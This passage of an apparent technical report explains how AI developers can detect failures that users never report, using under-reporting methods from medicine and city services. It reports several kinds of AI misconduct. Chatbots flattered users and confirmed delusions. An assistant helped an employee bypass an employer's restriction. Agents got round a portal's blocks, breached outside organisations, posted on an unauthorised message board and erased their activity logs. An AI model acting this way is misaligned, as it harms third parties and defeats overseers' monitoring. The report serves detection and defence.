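Drug regulators face the same problem. They rely partly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and most side effects go unreported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises Hazell and Shakir's review of 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies detected drug reactions in hospitals or general practices and then checked how many had been reported. Across 43 estimates, the median share of unreported reactions was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

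Even for specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada's reporting programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. In an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one centre, 71.6% of cases had been reported. A reporting rate measured in one place can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the harm is obvious and severe.

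Suppose the example service borrowed its reporting rate from medicine. Its reviewers confirm 450 visible failures a day among the complaints, and dividing 450 by the reporting rate gives an estimate of the daily total.

| Assumed share of failures reported | Estimated visible failures a day |
|---|---|
| 18% | 2,500 |
| 6% (the medical median) | 7,500 |
| 2% | 22,500 |

The true number is 15,000. The middle half of the medical estimates spans a ninefold range, so using one of them is little better than guessing.

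Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared drug reactions from ordinary reports with those found in a study that actively looked for them. They expressed both as rates per 10,000 daily doses, so that a difference in sales would not look like a difference in reporting. An AI developer could similarly compare complaints per 10,000 sessions with failures per 10,000 sessions that reviewers had read.

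This approach also works for private AI sessions because it doesn't require a second witness when the failure happens. It does require reviewers who can recognise a failure and permission to read sessions that nobody complained about. Unlike a hospital, which can examine the patient, a reviewer may have only the trace.

### What cities learn from duplicate reports

New York's 311 service receives more than three million reports a year of problems such as fallen trees. If one neighbourhood reports few fallen trees, it may have few of them, or its residents may not bother to report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two explanations without a separate count of fallen trees.

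They use the fact that several people may report the same tree. The first report shows that the problem exists. Every later report shows how readily people report a problem that is certainly there. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate *λ*, then

estimated *λ* = (reports after the first) / (time between the first report and the end of observation),

with both quantities added up over all incidents. Suppose the city watches three fallen trees for two, three and five days after their first reports, and receives one, zero and four further reports. That makes five reports in ten days, or one every two days. On average, then, a fallen tree has been lying there for two days before anyone reports it.

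The first report can't count towards the rate because the city knows only about trees that have been reported. The city also has to choose when to stop observing a tree without using information from after that point. If it always stopped just before the second report, it would find no duplicates and estimate a reporting rate of zero. Liu and colleagues stopped at the first inspection or repair, or after a fixed period if that came sooner. They also removed repeat reports by the same caller.

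The researchers applied the method to over 100,000 reports in New York and over 900,000 in Chicago. After they accounted for the type of incident, some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, areas with higher incomes and more graduates reported faster. Residents also reported hazards at substantially higher rates than minor problems. The researchers used storms as a check because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen.

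#### Whether AI failures have two witnesses

A private session usually has only one user, unlike a fallen tree that many people pass. Once the customer with the headphones has complained, nobody else can report the same conversation, and a second ticket from her doesn't count as a duplicate because it comes from the same caller. With no duplicates, the formula would give a reporting rate of zero, even though she has just reported a failure. Sessions with several readers are an exception, such as those in which an agent answers questions in a company's group chat.

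The method works better if the team treats the fault as the incident. Liu and colleagues suggest software bug reports as another use for their method, and one bug can affect thousands of people. In the example service, the faulty server pool broke every session with an attachment, 800 a day, and led to about 24 extra complaints a day. The complaints after the first are independent reports of the same fault.

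The team would learn from duplicates alone only that this fault draws 24 complaints a day. That count could come from 800 failures with a 3% reporting rate or from 80 with a 30% rate. The city doesn't have this problem because it wants to know how quickly someone reports each tree, so it doesn't need to count the people who walked past. The AI team's metadata shows 800 sessions with attachments on that pool, so the reporting rate is 24 divided by 800, or 3%.

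A team can therefore measure the reporting rate of each fault it diagnoses, taking the same precautions against repeat complaints and widely shared posts as in any other complaint count. The team should treat that rate as an upper estimate for other faults, because teams tend to diagnose the faults that users complain about most.

A fault shared by several groups of users can also show how readily each group complains. If the service assigns sessions to servers at random, the faulty pool affects English and Danish speakers alike, so a difference in complaints per affected session would reflect their willingness to report. But Danish complaints would be rare. If 2% of sessions are in Danish, the fault affects about 16 of them a day, and at a 3% reporting rate the team would receive about one Danish complaint every two days. The calculation also leaves out any fault that draws no complaints,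 however many sessions it affects.

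## Identify the failures that users do not report

A failure can go unreported for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Complaint-triggered tracing gives engineers a usable trace only if someone encounters the output, notices the error, cares about it and blames the system for it. That person must then be able and willing to report it, and the team must match the report to a stored trace.

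### The steps from failure to trace

Let *p*₁ to *p*₆ be the shares of failures that pass each step, counting only those that passed the steps before it. Then

share of failures that yield a useful trace = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

The table applies this to the 15,000 visible failures a day on the example service. A hurried user may overlook even a visible failure.

| Step | Share that pass (assumed) | Failures left each day | What the team misses if the step fails |
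|---|---|---|---|
| A person meets the output | 100% | 15,000 | Unattended pipelines, omissions |
| The person sees the error | 60% | 9,000 | Plausible errors |
| The person minds it | 50% | 4,500 | Failures that users like |
| The person blames the system | 50% | 2,250 | Errors put down to chance or to the user |
| The person has a channel and uses it | 20% | 450 | Users who leave without a word |
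| The team can match the report to a trace | 97% | 437 | Late or anonymous complaints |

The first five shares are invented, but they multiply to the 3% complaint rate used throughout. The last is the share of complaints that arrive within a thirty-day retention window.

Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of complaints. A feedback button that raised the fifth share from 20% to 40% would bring in 900 complaints a day about visible failures instead of 450. It would add almost no complaints about the 5,000 silent failures, because one of their first four shares is close to zero.

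### Nobody reads the output

Some AI systems work for hours or weeks without anyone looking at what they produce. In Wu's study, a person reading the output had caught most of the silent failures, so Wu introduced a weekly half-hour session, with no coding allowed, in which the operator checked for needless alerts, late messages, thin content and poor replies. The operator kept finding more problems in these sessions than the automated checks did. One person's digest can be reviewed this way, but a company whose agents write thousands of reports a night can't read them all.

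In an unattended pipeline, another agent is usually the first to read a wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested how well agents notice faults in the tools they use. The agents reacted to an explicit error message in 91.3% of 936 trials, but to a plausible wrong value in only 58.8% of 374 trials. They reacted to timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters at rates within a point of each other, although each requires a different response.

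The 58.8% overstates how often the agents detected a wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked. A wrong value therefore raised the reporting rate by 32 points, compared with 64.5 points for an explicit error. The search result in the headphone session was a plausible wrong value, and the agent passed it on.

#### Omissions

People are even less likely to notice an omission. Suppose a bank's sign-up agent fails to flag a suspicious client. The client has no reason to complain, the bank's staff see an ordinary new account, and anyone the client later defrauds has never used the agent. Even an engineer who opens the trace will see only steps that succeeded, and will miss the failure unless they know which step should have been there.

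Agents that write software make similar omissions. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, or about one in six. These mainly involved code that passed its tests but was not secure enough. Omissions at one stage of a pipeline also carried through to later stages. Both datasets were about security, so the rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary programming. However, a customer whose software works has no reason to complain until someone attacks it.

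An AI system can also leave needed advice out of a conversation. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, describes a group of users who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude told them their suspicions were confirmed and rarely questioned them or suggested professional help. A user who is convinced of a plot will not report that Claude failed to suggest help.

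### The user cannot see the error

Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and a British Columbia tribunal found it liable. Bajaj points out that no part of the system checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's policies. The passenger had little reason to check them either, since he had asked the chatbot to find out what the policy was.

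Potts and Sudhof call this pattern "the confidence trap", in which the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. The answer often contains precise details and realistic sources, which make it more convincing. In another pattern, "the silent mismatch", the AI pursues a different goal from the user's, but the reply is plausible enough that the conversation continues. Each of these patterns was more common in their sample than visible failure, which accounted for 12% of failed conversations.

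Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can run the code. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing. A team that ranks problems by complaints will therefore probably spend too much time on code.

AI models assigned the labels, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two models working from the same summaries of each conversation agreed closely on which conversations had failed and how visibly, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When they read the conversations themselves, kappa fell to 0.62.

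### The user likes the failure

A user may see exactly what the AI did and not report the failure because they are pleased with it. The best-documented example is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them excessively.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed every review.

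OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write replies that reward signals score highly. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

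The results of OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

Some of the experienced staff who try out each model said the update's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly reported. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

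| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and concluded that something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

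Ratings had favoured the fault in training and in the A/B test, but other user feedback and internal signals exposed it within days of release. OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed. One likely reason for the difference is that a thumbs-up records how someone felt about a single reply, while a person who compares several replies, or reads someone else's, can see that the model praises everything.

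OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

Training on ratings also makes complaints a worse measure of quality. Suppose an update makes 3,000 of the example service's daily visible failures so agreeable that users no longer recognise them as failures. Daily complaints fall from about 943 to 854, but the service still fails 20,000 times a day. A team that judged the update by complaints would record a 9% improvement.

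#### Ratings of disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) looked for a broader set of harms that users may welcome. The researchers call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead someone to form false beliefs, or to make judgements or act in ways that don't reflect their own values. They sampled 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. The researchers then applied the same grading to conversations that users had rated.

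| Scale | What the grader looked for | Share of thumbs-up where the potential was moderate or severe | Share of thumbs-up where the harm had apparently happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms or supplies false beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | The user hands personal decisions or messages to the AI | Above average | Well below average |

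In the last column, ratings fell only for the kinds of harm that users tended to recognise.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 760 sessions a day on the example service. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software.

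The ratings do not prove that people prefer to be disempowered. The researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations differ from those who don't. The grader also made mistakes. Its grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale an error of one level can turn "mild" into "moderate" and move a conversation into the group being compared.

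The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that learns from people's choices between replies and then scores new replies during training. They had it choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing from more replies did not make the chosen ones much more or less disempowering. Preference models may therefore be less of a problem than raw ratings, but this one did not reliably steer Claude away from disempowering replies.

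#### Experiments on sycophantic answers

Experiments can come closer to showing what people prefer, because researchers decide which version each person sees. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. When participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a sycophantic AI left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. It also increased their desire to keep using the model, which would look like success on a live service.

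In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

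Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it. On five-point scales, the version told to put accuracy before agreement scored lower than the uninstructed model by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the uninstructed model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

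However, participants did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the uninstructed model, which already agreed with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of test questions. Naveed and Fain also could not separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement.

Some evidence also suggests that people notice heavy flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic, all responding to personal and work conflicts. Trust and perceived competence rose as the replies went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell when they became sycophantic. Because the scenarios were set for them, participants may have spotted flattery more easily than they would in their own conversations.

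These results are consistent if people enjoy agreement until it becomes obvious. Mild sycophancy would then be the kind users are least likely to report, whereas flattery as crude as GPT-4o's soon attracts attention.

### The user blames something else

Even a user who notices a bad result and is bothered by it may not blame the system. An old and extreme example from outside AI is Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, which produced false discrepancies in branch accounts from 1999. According to Bajaj, the people checking the accounts assumed its output was correct, and more than 700 people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted.

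Some Claude users who regretted sending messages it had drafted blamed themselves. A typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others told Claude that it had made them do stupid things, which a team reading the conversations could treat as a complaint.

People can also blame chance for failures, especially when a service gets worse slowly. A user who gets one more poor answer a week has no particular session to report. Developers make the same mistake. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish complaints from normal variation in August 2025, and again in March 2026.

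Suppose a fault on the example service adds 100 visible failures on its first day, 200 on its second and so on. Users report 3% of them, so daily complaints rise by three each day. The table shows when daily complaints would reach three standard deviations above normal, first with Poisson variation alone and then with the more realistic 10% daily swings in the complaint rate.

| Standard deviation of daily complaints | Day on which the rise stands out | Extra failures by then |
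|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | About 50,000 |
| 99 | 99 | About 495,000 |

A fault that added 9,900 failures overnight would stand out on its first day, even with the larger swings. The slow fault takes 14 weeks to reach the same daily number, and by then nearly half a million sessions have failed. The team would do better to compare each week with a fixed period several months earlier, and to add up small rises over many days.

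### The user leaves without a word

On the assumed figures for the example service, 1,800 people a day see a failure, are bothered by it and blame the service but don't complain, which is four times as many as do.

The most common pattern Potts and Sudhof found was "the walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end to a conversation that had gone wrong. It was still common when they excluded conversations with only one user message. But satisfied users also leave without explanation, so a team that counted every sudden ending as a failure would often be wrong. Potts and Sudhof could tell the two apart only because a model had first judged whether each conversation had failed.

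Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users of Claude Code said they had cancelled their subscriptions because of its decline. A customer who cancels without comment still appears in the billing records, but those records don't identify which session, if any, led to the cancellation. The customer may have left because of a price rise or a better competitor.

Because departures also bring complaints down, the team should look at complaints and cancellations together, and compare customers who joined at the same time.

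### The report arrives without a trace

The last step can fail even when a user does everything right, for example if a screenshot is anonymous or the customer has zero data retention. Complaints that go through lawyers or regulators, like the Air Canada passenger's, are likely to arrive long after a thirty-day window has closed.

Bajaj's collection of public incidents gives a rough idea of how late failures can be discovered. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures, 72 hours across all the real incidents, and 720 hours (30 days) for failures of the evaluation system itself. About half of the evaluation-system failures would have been discovered only after the example service had deleted the first affected traces, though that median is based on only five incidents.

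### The estimate that 53% of public incidents were silent

Nineteen (53%) of the 36 public incidents in Bajaj's dataset were silent. This figure excludes the dataset's other 14 incidents, which are composites based on anonymised company experience.

| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Connection between model and application | 10 | 4 |
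| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 19 |

Evaluation failures are silent by definition, because they are failures of the checks that should have raised an alert. Excluding them lowers the share of silent failures to 14 of 31, or 45%. Even if the full set of 36 incidents were a random sample, the margin of error would put the share for that set anywhere from roughly 37% to 68%.

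The incidents are not a random sample. They come largely from court documents, regulators, company postmortems and the press, which are more likely to cover severe cases. They also exclude the most silent failures, those that nobody ever discovered. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person labelled only the type of failure, for 20 of the incidents, and agreed with Bajaj on all 20.

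The 53% figure also depends on Bajaj's broad definition of "silent", which includes failures discovered through late complaints. On the example service, 25% of failures are silent in the narrower sense, but nearly 98% lead to no complaint.

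## Detect harm to people outside the conversation

An AI agent can complete its user's task and still harm someone outside the session, such as the owner of a website it visited. That person may see only odd requests in a server log or a convincing email from a stranger, and may not suspect an AI system. Even if they do, they have no feedback button or session identifier, and may not know which company to contact.

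The user could report the harm but often has no reason to. Someone who uses a chatbot to write scam emails is pleased when they work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a milder case. An employee's AI assistant could not open some internal documents through the connection the company had approved. The employee asked whether another route would work, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The employee got the documents by bypassing a restriction set by the employer, who was not in the conversation.

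Suppose 100 of the example service's 5,000 silent failures a day harm an outsider. Users complain in 0.05% of silent failures, so the team would get one complaint from these sessions every 20 days.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had reached other organisations' systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) covers Anthropic's first three cases. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, September 2026) reports that Anthropic had found a fourth. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) mentions similar disclosures by Google and Meta. The table also includes two cases in which an agent exposed data from inside a company.

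| Incident | Setting | Date of the act | Developer knew by | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal agent exposes user and company data | Internal deployment | March | About two hours later | Unclear |
| Anthropic's models reach three outside organisations | Tests | From April | 30 July | Unclear |
| Google's models reach outside organisations | Tests | May | September | Unclear |
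| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Training or evaluation run | 19 June | 12 August | OpenAI, in a search of old logs |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Test | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |
| A coding assistant exposes its company's passwords | Deployment at a customer | Ten sessions over three weeks, reported in November | Unclear | NordLayer, a security vendor |

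For Anthropic and Google, the fourth column gives the date of disclosure or confirmation, and they may have known earlier.

Outsiders found further cases. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* that an independent researcher discovered in September that agents had repeatedly scanned a UN statistics site between April and June. The link to OpenAI is unconfirmed. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the forensics firm Asymmetric Security traced agent activity that took place on 55 organisations' sites between March and September. The firm had begun investigating only days before it published. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found more cases in public web archives, described in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*.

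IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 public incidents kept by the vendor Manifold Security. The median time from an agent's first act to disclosure was 70 days. That period includes any time the company spent deciding what to publish, so it doesn't show how long detection took. Like Bajaj's collection, the ledger omits incidents that nobody discovered.

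### What tests can show about systems in use

Most of these incidents happened in tests or training runs, where there were no customers to complain. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test without its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often deployed agents do such things.

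They are more useful for estimating how long a developer takes to connect harm elsewhere with its own records. Tests are easier in one respect, because the developer can keep its test logs and read them freely. In deployment, a customer may have zero data retention, or privacy rules may prevent engineers from reading the logs. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach within 54 days. If the example service had taken that long, it would have deleted the conversation 24 days earlier, at the end of its thirty-day retention window.

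Meta's agent exposed sensitive data for two hours before the exposure was caught, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. The case shows that a developer can act quickly when the exposed data is its own, but it is weak evidence of how soon a developer would notice harm to a stranger. The coding assistant sent passwords to an outside AI service for three weeks before the problem was found, in session after session of an engineer's routine work. That account comes from NordLayer, whose own monitoring product found the problem.

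### What the logs held

#### Hugging Face

OpenAI had records of the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach, and its staff had seen some of it weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and its message board, but OpenAI's technical report says the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When another alert followed on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not understand how significant the message board was.

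OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because it improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The independent review by METR and Redwood Research cannot settle how well OpenAI handled the early warnings, because OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

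Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems started a separate investigation, and a day later investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When OpenAI reported the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the host name of an OpenAI server and an account the agents had used on another company's service. The companies used those details to match their records without a session identifier.

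#### Medicare

In the Medicare case, too, the gap was in checking the logs. OpenAI's log must have been fairly detailed, because the company could later tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, what kinds of file its agent had read and that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Jose and Thomas report that Australia's systems had not detected the breach either.

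Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the later dates, from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. It emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, and staff found the message about 36 hours later. Faster detection would not have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email.

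#### The other cases

In some tests, a company other than the developer holds the logs. OpenAI's August account of tests by outside partners relies on an investigation by one partner, Irregular, into a model that had reached a real website. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers in the same test environment. A developer that hires a tester should agree with it in advance on how long the tester keeps its logs and who searches them.

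The coding assistant's sessions were recorded, and in one of them the assistant admitted, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output." Searching for such phrases takes little compute, but it would miss any session in which the assistant did not recognise its mistake.

It is less clear what the logs held in the Meta, Anthropic and Google cases. Anthropic found its fourth case after disclosing the first three, which suggests that at least some evidence had survived.

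Sometimes a developer knows about an incident and does not disclose it. OpenAI's agents posted messages to each other on a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity. Outside researchers reconstructed about 17,000 of the agents' posts from the wiki's public edit history, SiliconANGLE reports.

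### Search old logs once a pattern is known

After confirming one incident, a developer can search its existing records for others:

1. Describe the pattern in terms that software can search for, such as contact with a site that the task did not require.
2. Search the metadata of every session.
3. Have an LLM judge read the matching traces that still exist.
4. Have people confirm the serious cases, freeze their traces and notify the organisations affected.
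5. Add whatever the new cases have in common to the description, and search again.

OpenAI ran a search of this kind after the Hugging Face breach. It reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs in past runs, and used what it learned to make its monitors catch more. The review that found the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 25 September) cites one person's estimate that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents by mid-September. The number was still rising, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. By 1 October it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

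At that scale, even a search that wrongly flags only one run in 100,000 leaves 10,000 false alarms to read for every billion runs.

The bigger weakness is that a search finds only cases that resemble the known ones. Developers can check how much their search misses by using cases that outsiders discovered. If outsiders independently find 20 incidents, and the developer's search had already found 12 of them, the search's recall is about 60% for incidents that outsiders can see. This check requires comparing the cases one by one. When outside researchers published a reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack in September, OpenAI said their findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating, according to the AI Incident Database. That statement doesn't show how many of the details OpenAI had already found.

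### Review sequences of actions

Each step in a harmful session can look ordinary, because websites routinely refuse requests and most successful requests are harmless. In the Medicare case, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks. A reviewer has to see the refusal and the later success together to recognise the problem, so the trace should record both, with the site's address each time.

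OpenAI has already used a monitor to review its internal coding agents this way. AINews reports that the monitor examined tens of millions of action sequences and found every incident that employees had reported, as well as others that nobody had. This is good evidence that such a review catches incidents that complaints miss. But the incidents employees reported were probably easier to notice, so finding all of them does not show that the monitor finds nearly everything.

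According to the same summary, less than 0.1% of agent activity was outside the monitor's coverage. That figure applied to coding agents, while the evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach ran without such a monitor. A coverage figure should therefore include every place where the developer runs an agent with tools. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

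Who decides after an alert also matters. In another internal OpenAI deployment, described by IT Brief New Zealand, the monitor can pause a long session and let the user decide whether to continue. That works if the user would bear the harm, but the user may be happy to continue when someone else would bear it. In those cases, a person who doesn't benefit from the task should decide.

People who misuse a service deliberately may also spread the work over many sessions. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". To find such patterns, a team has to be able to link sessions from the same account, and it should disclose this linking in its privacy policy.

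### Give outsiders a way to report

A reporting form for outsiders should ask for things they are likely to have:

| What the outsider can supply | What the developer can compare it with |
|---|---|
| The time, with its time zone | Times of the agents' tool calls |
| The address of the affected site | Addresses the agents contacted |
| The address from which the requests came | Addresses the developer's servers use |
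| Names of accounts the agent created or used | Stored tool inputs |
| The exact words of a message or post | Stored outputs |

The time and address together are usually enough to narrow the search. The example service handles about 41,700 sessions an hour. Suppose 10% of them contact an outside website, and one in 1,000 of those sessions contacts the site in question. Searching by time alone would leave about 4,200 sessions to check, while searching by both would leave about four.

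The Medicare breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. An engineer could easily overlook the time difference, search the wrong day and find nothing.

The developer can search this way only if it logs the time and address of every outside request. If 100,000 sessions a day contact a website, each makes five requests, and each record takes 200 bytes, the log grows by 100 MB a day. That is about 18 GB in six months, which is very little compared with the service's other metadata. These records would often be kept longer than the stored conversation, so the developer could still identify the session and warn the victim even if it could no longer see why the agent acted that way.

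A search by address can still miss the session. Smalley reports that some agents tried to send requests through other companies' services, and the developer's log might show only those services instead of the final destination. Asymmetric also found signs that agents had erased records of their activity, so the developer should store its log where agents can't change it.

The form will also attract mistaken and malicious reports. Before sharing any results, the developer should check that the person reporting controls the affected site or account. The developer should not share the user's conversation. Even confirming a match can reveal that one of its users was interested in a particular clinic or law firm.

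Outsiders who don't know which developer to contact need another way to report harm. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, but it has no access to developers' logs. Regulators may be able to do more. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) says Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly reached personal data.

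Developers can help by publishing details that potential victims can compare with their own logs. OpenAI announced a framework for disclosing agent incidents on 16 September, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Probes Rogue Agents After 53 Images From ChatGPT Users Leaked* says it favours openness even when an incident's significance is uncertain. But only 12% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger came with the exact model and version. The dates of the activity and the addresses the agents used would be even more useful to someone checking a server log.

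## Add triggers that do not need a complaint

To keep traces of failures that nobody reports, a developer needs software that flags suspicious sessions automatically. The evidence can come from what the user does next, the agent's tools, events weeks later, or another model that reads the session.

### Watch what users do next

Many users who don't complain still react to a failure by rephrasing the question, pressing "regenerate", undoing an edit or leaving. Software can detect these reactions with little computation, for instance by comparing each message with the previous one, or by checking an hour later how much of the generated code is still in the file.

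Liu and colleagues (2025) counted how often users' follow-up messages to chatbots contain feedback, including praise, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing information. They labelled conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare anonymous chatbots.

| Position of the user's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
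| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

A trigger that fired on every such message would select most conversations that continue past the first answer. It would select no conversations with only one user message, which made up most of Potts and Sudhof's WildChat sample.

This feedback is also a noisy sign of failure, because much of it reflects an incomplete request. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a mistake. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model decide whether each piece of real feedback would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% would.

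Detecting feedback automatically is also difficult. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, found 36% of the feedback in Liu and colleagues' hand-labelled conversations, and 61% of its flags were correct. By the counts in the table, 83% of follow-up messages contained feedback, so flagging every one would have been correct more often. A current model would probably do better.

An undone edit is more specific than a rephrased question because it shows which work the user rejected. But programmers also delete good code when their plans change, and someone who trusts insecure code will keep it.

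#### Combine several weak signs

A team can rank sessions by several of these signs together. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) did this with rules that need no language model. The rules check for corrections, near-identical replies, requests for a human, tool calls that achieve nothing and repeated calls with the same inputs. They also check for thanks, to find sessions that went well.

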